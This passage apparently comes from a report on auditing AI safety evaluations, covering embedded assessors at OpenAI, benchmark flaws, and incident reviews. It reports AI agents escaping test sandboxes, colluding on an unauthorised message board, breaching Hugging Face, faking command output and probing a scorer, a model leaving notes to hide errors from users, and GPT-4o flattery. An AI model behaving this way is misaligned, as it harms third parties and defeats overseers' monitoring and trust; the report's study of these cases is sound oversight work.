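2. Demanding tests and red-teaming do not provoke it.
3. No model has tried it while in use inside OpenAI.
4. Any reasoning that led a model to subversion would be detectable.

Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and training snapshots, training data, evaluation results and records of flagged behaviour. It will also provide access to researchers who can explain them.

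UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites OpenAI's finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from the user. Apollo will be able to see which behaviour the training rewarded, so it could check whether this kind of concealment led to higher rewards.

Two of the claims are narrower than those Apollo Research set out in October in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). The second October claim was that strong evaluations suggest a model has no *propensity* for subversion. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could satisfy the November version but not the October one. The fourth October claim was that subversive reasoning *would be detected*, which is stronger than saying it is detectable. Reasoning is detectable if a person who looked for it could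 find it, even if none of the monitors in use would notice it. The narrower claims are more realistic for a four-month pilot, but they give less support to a decision to keep using a model.

The third claim is hard to establish by reading samples. If Apollo read 3,000 randomly chosen records of internal use and found no attempt at subversion, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence, even if Apollo had overlooked nothing. If staff had used the model a million times, there could have been about 1,000 attempts. An automated monitor could read every record, but it would help only if it could recognise subversive reasoning, so the third claim depends heavily on the fourth.

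#### Transluce

Transluce's task is the closest to an audit of evaluations as defined here. For six weeks from early December, its staff will review the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs after a model's main training, to see how well these capture deception, manipulation and *reward hacking* (getting credit for a task without doing it as intended). According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the staff can also use some of their own tests and read many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. The transcripts could reveal bad behaviour that doesn't appear in the evaluation results.

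OpenAI will cover only the computing, equipment and workspace, and Transluce is taking no payment from it. Transluce can ask for more access as the work proceeds, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

#### METR and Goodfire

METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It will look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and can set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to give. The two organisations have also reached a preliminary agreement on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

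In October, METR published a proposal for alignment assessments to help outsiders understand the worst outcomes a developer's AI agents could plausibly cause. Mother Jones reports that METR ideally wanted assessors to have access to code and infrastructure, including training code, similar to what an employee studying the same kinds of questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement would be "less expansive" than this proposal.

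Goodfire specialises in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It is closer to helping OpenAI improve its models than to auditing the company's evaluations of them.

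### Who can talk to whom, and what they can publish

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR called for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The table compares the terms of the three arrangements whose published rules are the most detailed, based on descriptions by Infobae, UA.News, Mother Jones, Mowshowitz and Transluce.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
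|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with staff | As with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except on excluded subjects | With staff chosen by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | With researchers approved in advance by OpenAI |
| Control over publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo reaches its own conclusions | Transluce has editorial control but can't publish results on internal-only models |
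| Redactions | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to discuss redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions | Transluce can say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

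These terms are better than those of the summer pilot at OpenAI, under which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Readers who know that something is missing can at least treat the conclusion with more caution.

The limit on what Transluce can publish about internal-only models could still leave readers with the wrong impression. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and if it found that an evaluation worked well on a released model but failed on the newer internal one, it would be allowed to publish only the first result. Someone with authority would learn of the failure, though, because Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

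Apollo faces a similar problem with information from employees, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This prevents one person's mistaken recollection from becoming a finding, but also lets OpenAI block publication of an accurate account that Apollo can't prove. Apollo can then say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

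The rules on first contact may discourage some employees from speaking to the assessors. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee approaches Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who thought a test was misleading could therefore not discuss it with Apollo in confidence.

### Does the programme keep Altman's promise?

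On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. He said they would have "employee-like access" to internal company systems. Many AI safety researchers think the November agreements fall far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help assessors find their blind spots.

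OpenAI defends the access as already deep. In its announcement, quoted by ITPro, it offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI also told reporters that assessors can ask to speak to additional employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step. AI companies also worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, and METR will work with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

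The critics are right about the first phase. The strongest evidence comes from Transluce, which says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access and has little reason to play it down. Fear of leaks doesn't fully explain the difference, since Anthropic faces the same risk and has given METR more freedom. But Anthropic has given those terms to only one organisation, and the lowest tier of its programme restricts publication more tightly than OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce.

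Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and says nobody forced OpenAI to do this. He thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's earlier, stronger promise but plausibly satisfy the White House accord that OpenAI signed in September, which calls for independent assessments of safety controls. OpenAI's announcement cited the accord but not the promise, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that the company may be retreating from the promise.

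Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that, even with access, such programmes may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on development decisions. The Anthropic arrangement has already led to a METR report on the pace of the company's research. OpenAI's programme will take longer to judge because Transluce isn't due to start until December. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but haven't finalised the details.

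## What can an audit show after release?

The later evidence in a post-deployment audit comes from rechecking tests and from investigating incidents. People recheck a test by looking for mistakes in its questions, scoring or statistics. When a model does something harmful or unexpected, investigators ask whether the evaluation should have given a warning.

A mistake in a widely used test affects every model report that relies on the test. In 2026, three organisations found serious mistakes in tests they had built or recommended, which covered coding, mathematics and long tasks. These tests matter for safety, even though they don't measure whether a model could help with an attack. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tracking and forecasting progress in autonomous software engineering as an important part of the company's safety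 framework.

### Two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix a real fault in open-source software. The model receives a description of the fault and the unrepaired code, writes a change, and passes if the change satisfies a set of hidden automated tests. The original 2023 version contained many problems on which a correct answer could fail. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and published a curated set of 500 called SWE-bench Verified.

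In February 2026, OpenAI reported that this review had missed many flaws. At least six experienced engineers had examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and another team had checked every flaw they reported. In 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%), faults in the tests or the description made the problem extremely difficult or impossible to solve. The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the 138, was a test that required one particular way of writing the code, such as using a function name that was not in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

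OpenAI chose the 138 problems because o3 failed to solve them, so the 59.4% can't be applied to all 500. Faulty tests are one reason models fail, so they will be more common among failed problems than in the full set. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the share for the full set would be 82 in 500, or 16.4%. The true share is probably higher, because models tend to pass problems whose tests are too lenient, and an audit of failures would rarely find those.

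If models could not solve those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9%, after gaining only six percentage points in six months, so a reader could easily have mistaken a limit of the test for a limit of the models. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, its written reasoning included a detail that appeared in the software's later release notes but not in the problem description. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems, which means their training data had included these.

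Overly strict tests therefore lowered the scores while memorised answers raised them, and the total doesn't show how far these errors cancelled out.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited that one too and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty, and OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times before a researcher made the final judgement, and 200 tasks were found to be broken (27.4% of the public set). In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is that about 30% are broken.

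Unlike the 59.4%, this estimate describes the whole public set, but it leaves out any faults in the 445 tasks that the filter passed, because neither review covered them. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an outsider's audit of the full set, which found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's higher figure, because OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass. The best models scored 80.3% on the public tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through lenient tests, good guesses or memory.

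The outsider reported the problems to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June, before OpenAI published its audit. An auditor reviewing a model report from the spring should therefore judge the developer's conduct separately from its score, because the developer may have followed the best advice available and still reported a score that is poor evidence.

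### FrontierMath

An audit after release can find many errors in a test even when its owner has already audited it and found few. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and second reviews of a random sample, commissioned by Epoch AI, found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI then had people check the results. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI repaired 135 of the original 350 and removed 12.

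Chance in sampling can't plausibly explain the difference between 5% and 42%. If 42% of the problems contained errors that a reviewer would recognise, the chance of finding errors in no more than one problem, even in a sample of 20, would be about 0.03%. The reviewers more likely missed most of the errors or counted only some kinds. A problem that takes a mathematician several days to solve also takes a long time to check, and AI models have become much better at checking. OpenAI saw the same with its coding benchmarks, where models made it practical to look for flaws that had been too expensive to find on a large scale. A favourable audit from two years ago may therefore reflect the limits of the tools available then more than the quality of the test.

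Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the benchmark's questions. OpenAI has access to the questions and solutions except for a holdout of 50. An auditor comparing OpenAI's scores with a competitor's would want to see the results on those 50 separately.

### METR's time horizons

A test can have sound questions and still produce a wrong figure because of an error in the statistics. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to a model's results on about 230 tasks. For a task that takes a person time t, the estimated chance of success is:

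p = 1 ÷ ( 1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)) )

Here h is the time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation mistakenly included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve a little too shallow.

This could make a strong model look stronger, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, and the test has few longer tasks to show where the model starts to fail. If β is 1, the curve falls to 50% at eight hours. If β is 0.9, it falls to 50% at about 9.3 hours, although the model's results are the same. METR's correction reduced the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

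Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, then looked for other weaknesses. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that some of them matter more than the mistake did. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, which fell to just over seven when Barry left out the publicly available tasks. He also changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved on the model's real performance, the estimated horizon fell to nine hours, because the curve no longer had to stay shallow to account for a few failures on easy tasks.

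Barry thinks the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty. METR's published ranges already allow for it, and often run from about half the central estimate to about double. A 20% correction is well within such a range. A developer that compared the whole range with a threshold would rarely need to revise its conclusion, but one that relied on the central estimate might.

| Test | Who built it | Who re-examined it | What they found |
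|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, from an earlier benchmark | OpenAI | Faults in 59.4% of 138 problems that o3 often failed; signs of memorised answers |
| SWE-bench Pro | Another organisation | OpenAI, and separately an outsider | About 30% of public tasks broken, by OpenAI's estimate; 15–24% unsolvable, by the outsider's |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, with OpenAI's funding | Epoch AI | Errors in 42% of problems |
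| Time horizons | METR | METR | A statistical mistake that raised recent results by an amount whose removal cut them by up to 20% |

Most of these corrections came from the tests' own makers, who published them despite the embarrassment, which counts in favour of internal checking. But the makers also decided when to look, and they had the questions, answers and results. When a developer uses a private biology test in a release decision, nobody outside the company can do the same checks unless the developer gives them access.

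### The Hugging Face breach

Incidents can expose faults that re-reading a test would not. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to exploit weaknesses in software. The agents escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI and outside investigators published separate reports on 26 August.

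#### What the investigators could see

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI originally agreed to two days, then invited them back twice. The extra visits made a large difference to the evidence. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used an unauthorised message board, whether or not those agents had joined the attack.

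They had about 1,300 transcripts in total, including the models' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They tested how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that wrote each one. They concluded from this that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

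The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model, an internal research model that OpenAI had locked away after the incident. The agreed questions covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the planned repairs would work. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

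METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. But Wijk and colleagues admit they worried that a report of this kind might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

#### Relying on AI to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which may have made its conduct look more innocent.

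GPT-5.6 Sol had itself accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out. The records were also flawed because the agents had experimented with faking the recorded output of their own commands. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports more than 96 transcripts with such fakes, all small and easy to notice.

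Mother Jones called the result "not exactly a complete study" and quoted Greenblatt's own complaint that the AI analysis was often wrong or overconfident. The criticism is fair, but it applies less to the number of messages on the board, which doesn't depend much on an AI's judgement. Readers should treat descriptions of what the agents were trying to achieve as provisional, because they rely heavily on that judgement.

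#### What they concluded about the evaluation

At OpenAI's request, the investigators considered whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour and concluded that it had. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. This was unintentional. Agents with an impossible task looked widely for ways to cheat, found each other on the message board, and began working together on methods that would help all of them. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

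Figures in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) support this explanation. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

The scoring was also faulty. The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer, because the published description of the benchmark said so. OpenAI's version made no such check, so an agent could have received full marks for an answer obtained by cheating. This may have happened before. If at least 30% of the 898 tasks, or about 270, were impossible, OpenAI's models should have failed at least that many, but the published figures show only 198 failures. If both figures are right and refer to the same tasks, models had given the correct answer to at least 70 tasks that they could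 not have solved as intended.

The score could also have been too low, because a test of hacking ability would count an agent as failing if it spent days helping to break into a real company and never submitted an answer to its own task. An auditor who saw only the final scores could have missed both errors. The transcripts revealed them, and also showed why any later audit of a similar test should check what the model does when a task has no solution.

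### Hindsight and near misses

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This *hindsight bias* is a particular danger for auditors, who usually begin work after the outcome is known.

OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, which led to a security investigation and a pause in some evaluations. OpenAI allowed experiments to restart on 7 July. The people leading the response to the outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI acknowledges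 in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to act sooner.

Whether the staff on call made a bad decision depends on what else they were seeing. Suppose that 20 alerts in a year involve agents communicating without permission, and that one comes before a serious breach. Someone who starts from the breach sees only the alert that came before it, but for the person on call, each alert had a 5% chance of leading to one. It might still be right to stop, since pausing an evaluation does little harm compared with a breach at another company. Staff could have used that reasoning at the time, because it doesn't rely on knowing what happened next.

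An auditor can guard against hindsight bias by showing reviewers the 27 June alert among other alerts, many of which led to nothing, without revealing the outcomes. If the reviewers pick it out as unusually serious, the staff probably should have too.

OpenAI's review shows how hindsight can affect technical evidence. After the incident, OpenAI made its automated monitor better at recognising the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, then ran it over old training records. It found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. This is useful evidence about how the behaviour developed, but OpenAI did not have the improved monitor at the time. An auditor who wants to know what OpenAI could have noticed then should also run the old monitor on those records.

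The bigger difficulty is missing data. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The June alert would have counted as one if the agents had stopped there, and the public would probably never have heard of it. Reports written after a breach have the same limitation as OpenAI's sample of o3's failures. They contain only the cases that went wrong, so nobody can use them to work out how often similar warnings lead to no harm. Auditors need a record of every such alert, made before anyone knows which ones matter. Embedded evaluators could help keep this record.

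Some incidents may never be formally reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that European reporting rules may not cover the internal model responsible for most of the attack. METR has called for fuller investigations that trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and check whether the developer's remedies address them. It expects such investigations to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wants investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, and suggests requiring this by law if companies won't agree.

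#### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had real-world incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations. It published a post about three of these on 30 July 2026, and Shostack + Associates' *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident* lists that post among the related disclosures. Anadolu Agency reported at the time that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

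These incidents reveal a fault in how Anthropic ran the tests, whatever the scores were. The word "misconfigured" doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour, though. A model that attacks a real company because it believes the company is part of an exercise has made a different mistake from one that knows the target is real and continues. An auditor would need the transcripts to tell which happened. Roughly three months passed between the earliest of these tests and the disclosure, so an auditor who had searched for incidents in June could have found none and wrongly concluded that none had occurred.

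### GPT-4o and the test that was missing

An older case shows how an evaluation can fail even if every score is accurate. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In May, OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked flattery, and the company released the model because of the favourable results. It later called this the wrong decision.

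An auditor could have repeated all those tests and got the same scores. The faults were in what the tests covered and in how OpenAI weighed the results against the testers' doubts. The user trial may have made matters worse, since people often like being flattered. This case is less vulnerable to hindsight bias than most because the testers raised their doubts before the release.

### Why a lack of incidents proves little

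A year without an incident does not prove that a developer's evaluation was right, because there are many other possible explanations. Perhaps nobody tried to misuse the model, or people who wanted to cause harm chose a different one. The safeguards may have stopped attempts at misuse, which would be evidence that the safeguards worked, not that the model lacked the ability to cause harm. Or harm may have occurred without anyone tracing it to the model.

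A year without a visible incident should change an auditor's mind very little. Suppose an auditor is 70% confident in a developer's conclusion that a model can't give serious help with an attack. Suppose also that the chance of a visible incident within a year is 1% if the conclusion is right, perhaps because someone wrongly blames the model, and 10% if it is wrong, since serious attackers are rare.

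| What happens in the year | Chance if the conclusion is right | Chance if it is wrong | Auditor's new confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | 99% | 90% | 72% |
| An incident | 1% | 10% | 19% |

A year without incidents is the likely result in either case, so it raises the auditor's confidence by only two percentage points. Even five such years would raise it only to 79%, and few models stay in use that long. An incident would be far more informative than a year without one, though the difference would be smaller for a common failure such as flattery, which would show up within days. A period without incidents is therefore good evidence about frequent, visible problems but poor evidence about rare, severe ones, which are the main reason for testing dangerous abilities.

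### Comparing predictions with what happened

A stronger test of an evaluation is whether it correctly predicted a result that could have been different. For a model in ordinary use, none of the accounts above compares a forecast made before release with a figure measured afterwards. OpenAI's explanation of GPT-4o describes what the company's tests missed, and its review of the Hugging Face incident reconstructs how the behaviour grew.

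Developers could do this with few new tools or procedures. Before release, a developer could predict how often the model will deceive users, how often its filters will block legitimate requests, or how soon someone will find a reliable way past them. For example, it might predict deception in no more than one in 10,000 conversations, which would mean at most about ten cases in a random sample of 100,000. If reviewers examined such a sample and found 30, the auditor would have good reason to doubt the evaluation. The reviewers would need to use the same definition of deception as the original test and know how many cases they were likely to miss.

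One prediction is rarely enough to judge a developer's methods, because an unlikely event may have happened. A series of predictions is more useful. Suppose a developer makes ten independent forecasts, each with 90% confidence, and only six come true. If that confidence was justified, six or fewer would come true only about 1.3% of the time. The auditor also needs to see all ten forecasts, because a developer who could choose which ones to publish after seeing the results could make almost any record look good.

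Predictions about severe harm are harder to check because developers usually act on them. If an evaluation predicts that a model could help with an attack, and the developer adds safeguards that work, no attack follows and the outcome looks the same as if the prediction had been wrong. Developers can avoid this problem by making separate predictions for the model with and without its safeguards. Auditors can then check the prediction about the unprotected model in controlled tests, using better methods than were available at release, and compare the prediction about the safeguards with the attacks that people actually attempt.

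## How do published evaluations score, and how far do scorers agree?

Few outsiders can see a developer's forecasts or repeat its private tests, but anyone can grade its model report. The groups that have done so found that most reports leave out much of what a reader needs to judge the tests. Their grades need checking too, because two careful readers can disagree about whether the same page meets a criterion.

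### Three model reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of their time, so their scores are probably higher than those of the industry as a whole would be. Some other companies had published no report on their best model, or one with too little information to compare. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the scores reflect what developers chose to disclose without it.

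STREAM has 28 criteria, or 23 if each set of alternatives counts as one. At least one report met the minimum for 16 of the 23 on at least one test, and at least one report earned full credit for eight of those 16. No report met the minimum for the other seven. The most notable omissions were an example question, a full account of elicitation, and a statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

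No single test in the table came close to meeting 16 criteria.

| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Best-reported test | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best-reported tests | 5 of 19 | 26% |

The first and third rows have the same number of met criteria, but their shares differ by seven percentage points because three more criteria applied to the Opus 4 test. A scorer therefore has to decide which criteria apply before judging whether the report meets them.

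These counts give minimal and full answers equal weight. Under STREAM's points system, a report that copied the best available reporting on every criterion would earn eight full points and eight half points, or 12 out of 23 (52%). Developers could therefore improve a lot by copying each other's best reporting and still fall well short of the standard.

Developers even reported results from the same test differently. All three reports included a version of SecureBio's virology test, but none gave both labelled confidence intervals, which show how precise the model's score is, and human scores, which allow a comparison with experts. Google DeepMind gave only the intervals, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave only the human scores.

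Google DeepMind's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and showed moderate progress. Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests, and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that one comparison is uneven, because the human experts took the harder multiple-response form of the virology test while Gemini took the single-answer form. The other five comparisons would still give a reader a very different impression of the model from the one given by Google DeepMind's chart.

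#### Why some details are missing

Developers may have reasons for the gaps, since an example question could reveal something dangerous or end up in a future model's training data. However, Anthropic's report describes a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons so generally that readers can't tell whether models had to provide facts or plans. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the sensitive parts removed, as OpenAI did for an earlier study in 2024. Publishing a single question would contaminate very little of the test.

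Details of elicitation might help attackers or competitors, but an attestation could take their place.

Developers may also prefer to weigh all the evidence together rather than commit to a rule. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but did not explain how the results would combine to change its conclusion. This is the weakest of the three excuses, because Reed and colleagues ask only for an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk, and the developer could revise that set later.

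### Who ran the test, and who paid

Staufer and colleagues used the nine items of their audit card to grade 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. They scored each report on each item, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive.

The average score was 0.86, below the "minimal" level. Reports scored highest on their limitations (1.30) and on the purpose and scope of the evaluation (1.25). They scored lowest on the evaluators' access and resources (0.35) and on integrity (0.15), which covers how the evaluators were selected and paid.

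The integrity average comes from three reports that scored one point each; the other 17 scored zero. All three were developers' own reports. The seven from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes all scored zero, although readers of an outside evaluation have the most reason to ask who paid for it. A zero means that the report didn't address conflicts of interest, not that the evaluator had one. Across all nine items, the outside evaluators scored slightly higher than the developers, averaging 0.97 against 0.80.

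Scores can vary widely between reports from the same organisation. Google DeepMind's four documents ranged from 0.56 for a model card on Gemma 2 to 1.44 for a paper on Gemini 1.5, so a good score for one report is weak evidence about the quality of the organisation's next one.

### Checking a hundred thousand results by computer

People can grade only a small number of reports by hand. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) describes software that collects public test results into standard records and flags what is missing. The software covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

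The software treats each combination of model, benchmark and scoring measure as a separate case. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one setting that another evaluator would need to repeat the test. In 93.9%, it lacked the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Every record for tests of AI agents lacked the plan and limits the agent worked under.

Developers' own records were the least complete. Across the 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outside party had reported results, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% on average.

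Reuel and colleagues found that the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for, but this low figure partly reflects gaps in their source. Their software takes descriptions of benchmarks from a separate collection, which had entries for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the typical benchmark probably has no entry. Similarly, a setting missing from a record might appear in a document that nobody had converted for the software.

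For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results, so readers can rarely compare a developer's score with anyone else's. Where several parties had reported, 7.2% of pairs showed a gap between scores above a 5% threshold. The share rises to 52% (94 of 181) among cases where different organisations reported the same measure. The threshold ignores chance variation, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

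Reuel and colleagues assign no grades or pass marks. Their software mostly checks whether a field has been filled in, so it can apply the same rule to every record, which removes one source of disagreement between scorers. A human reader, or an AI whose judgement somebody has checked, still has to decide whether an explanation of elicitation is good enough.

### Grades from 2026

The STREAM scores don't cover the latest models, since all three developers have released newer ones. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, but three reports from one spring can't show a trend.

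The closest 2026 equivalent is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. Risk assessment, one of the index's six subjects, includes tests for dangerous abilities, elicitation, human uplift studies and independent review of each company's evaluations.

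Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment. Meta received a D+ and xAI a D−, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. These grades are for companies, so they don't show what a particular model report left out. The risk assessment category also covers rewards for people who find security flaws, and each reviewer could decide how much weight to give each part.

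Such grades are hard to compare over time. According to Stanford University (2025), the average score in its Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers companies' transparency in general, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The Stanford team changed the indicators between editions. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* also reports that of the nine companies in both editions, all prepared their own reports in 2024 but only seven did in 2025. For six companies in the 2025 edition, the team gathered the information itself and used an AI agent to look for anything it had missed. The lower average could reflect less transparency, harder indicators or information that the team couldn't find.

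### How Reed and colleagues settled their scores

Scorers sometimes disagree because one of them overlooks a detail. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined documentation for five frontier models and 100 other model cards and found 947 different section names. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. Scorers can also find the same sentence but disagree about whether it is detailed enough.

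Reed and colleagues' procedure deals with both kinds. For most tests, two analysts worked independently. For each criterion, they recorded the relevant details from the report, made a judgement and wrote a short rationale. All three authors then met and resolved most disagreements by consensus and a few by majority vote. Finally, they sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before settling the scores.

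The companies could point out details that both analysts had missed. But a company has little reason to challenge a score unless it is too low, so this step is more likely to raise scores than lower them. The three authors also helped write STREAM, so they probably agree about its meaning more often than outsiders would.

The three authors had less time for the Gemini 2.5 Pro report, which received the lowest scores. Only one analyst scored it at first. All three authors then discussed it in detail, but no one else scored it independently.

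Reed and colleagues accept that reasonable observers using the same rubric could disagree with some of their assessments. They don't report in the main text how often the two analysts disagreed before the meeting, so a reader can't tell whether the analysts had to settle a few borderline cases or many.

### What an agreement figure would add

Suppose two analysts independently judge one report on 23 criteria, using only "met" and "unmet". The numbers here are invented.

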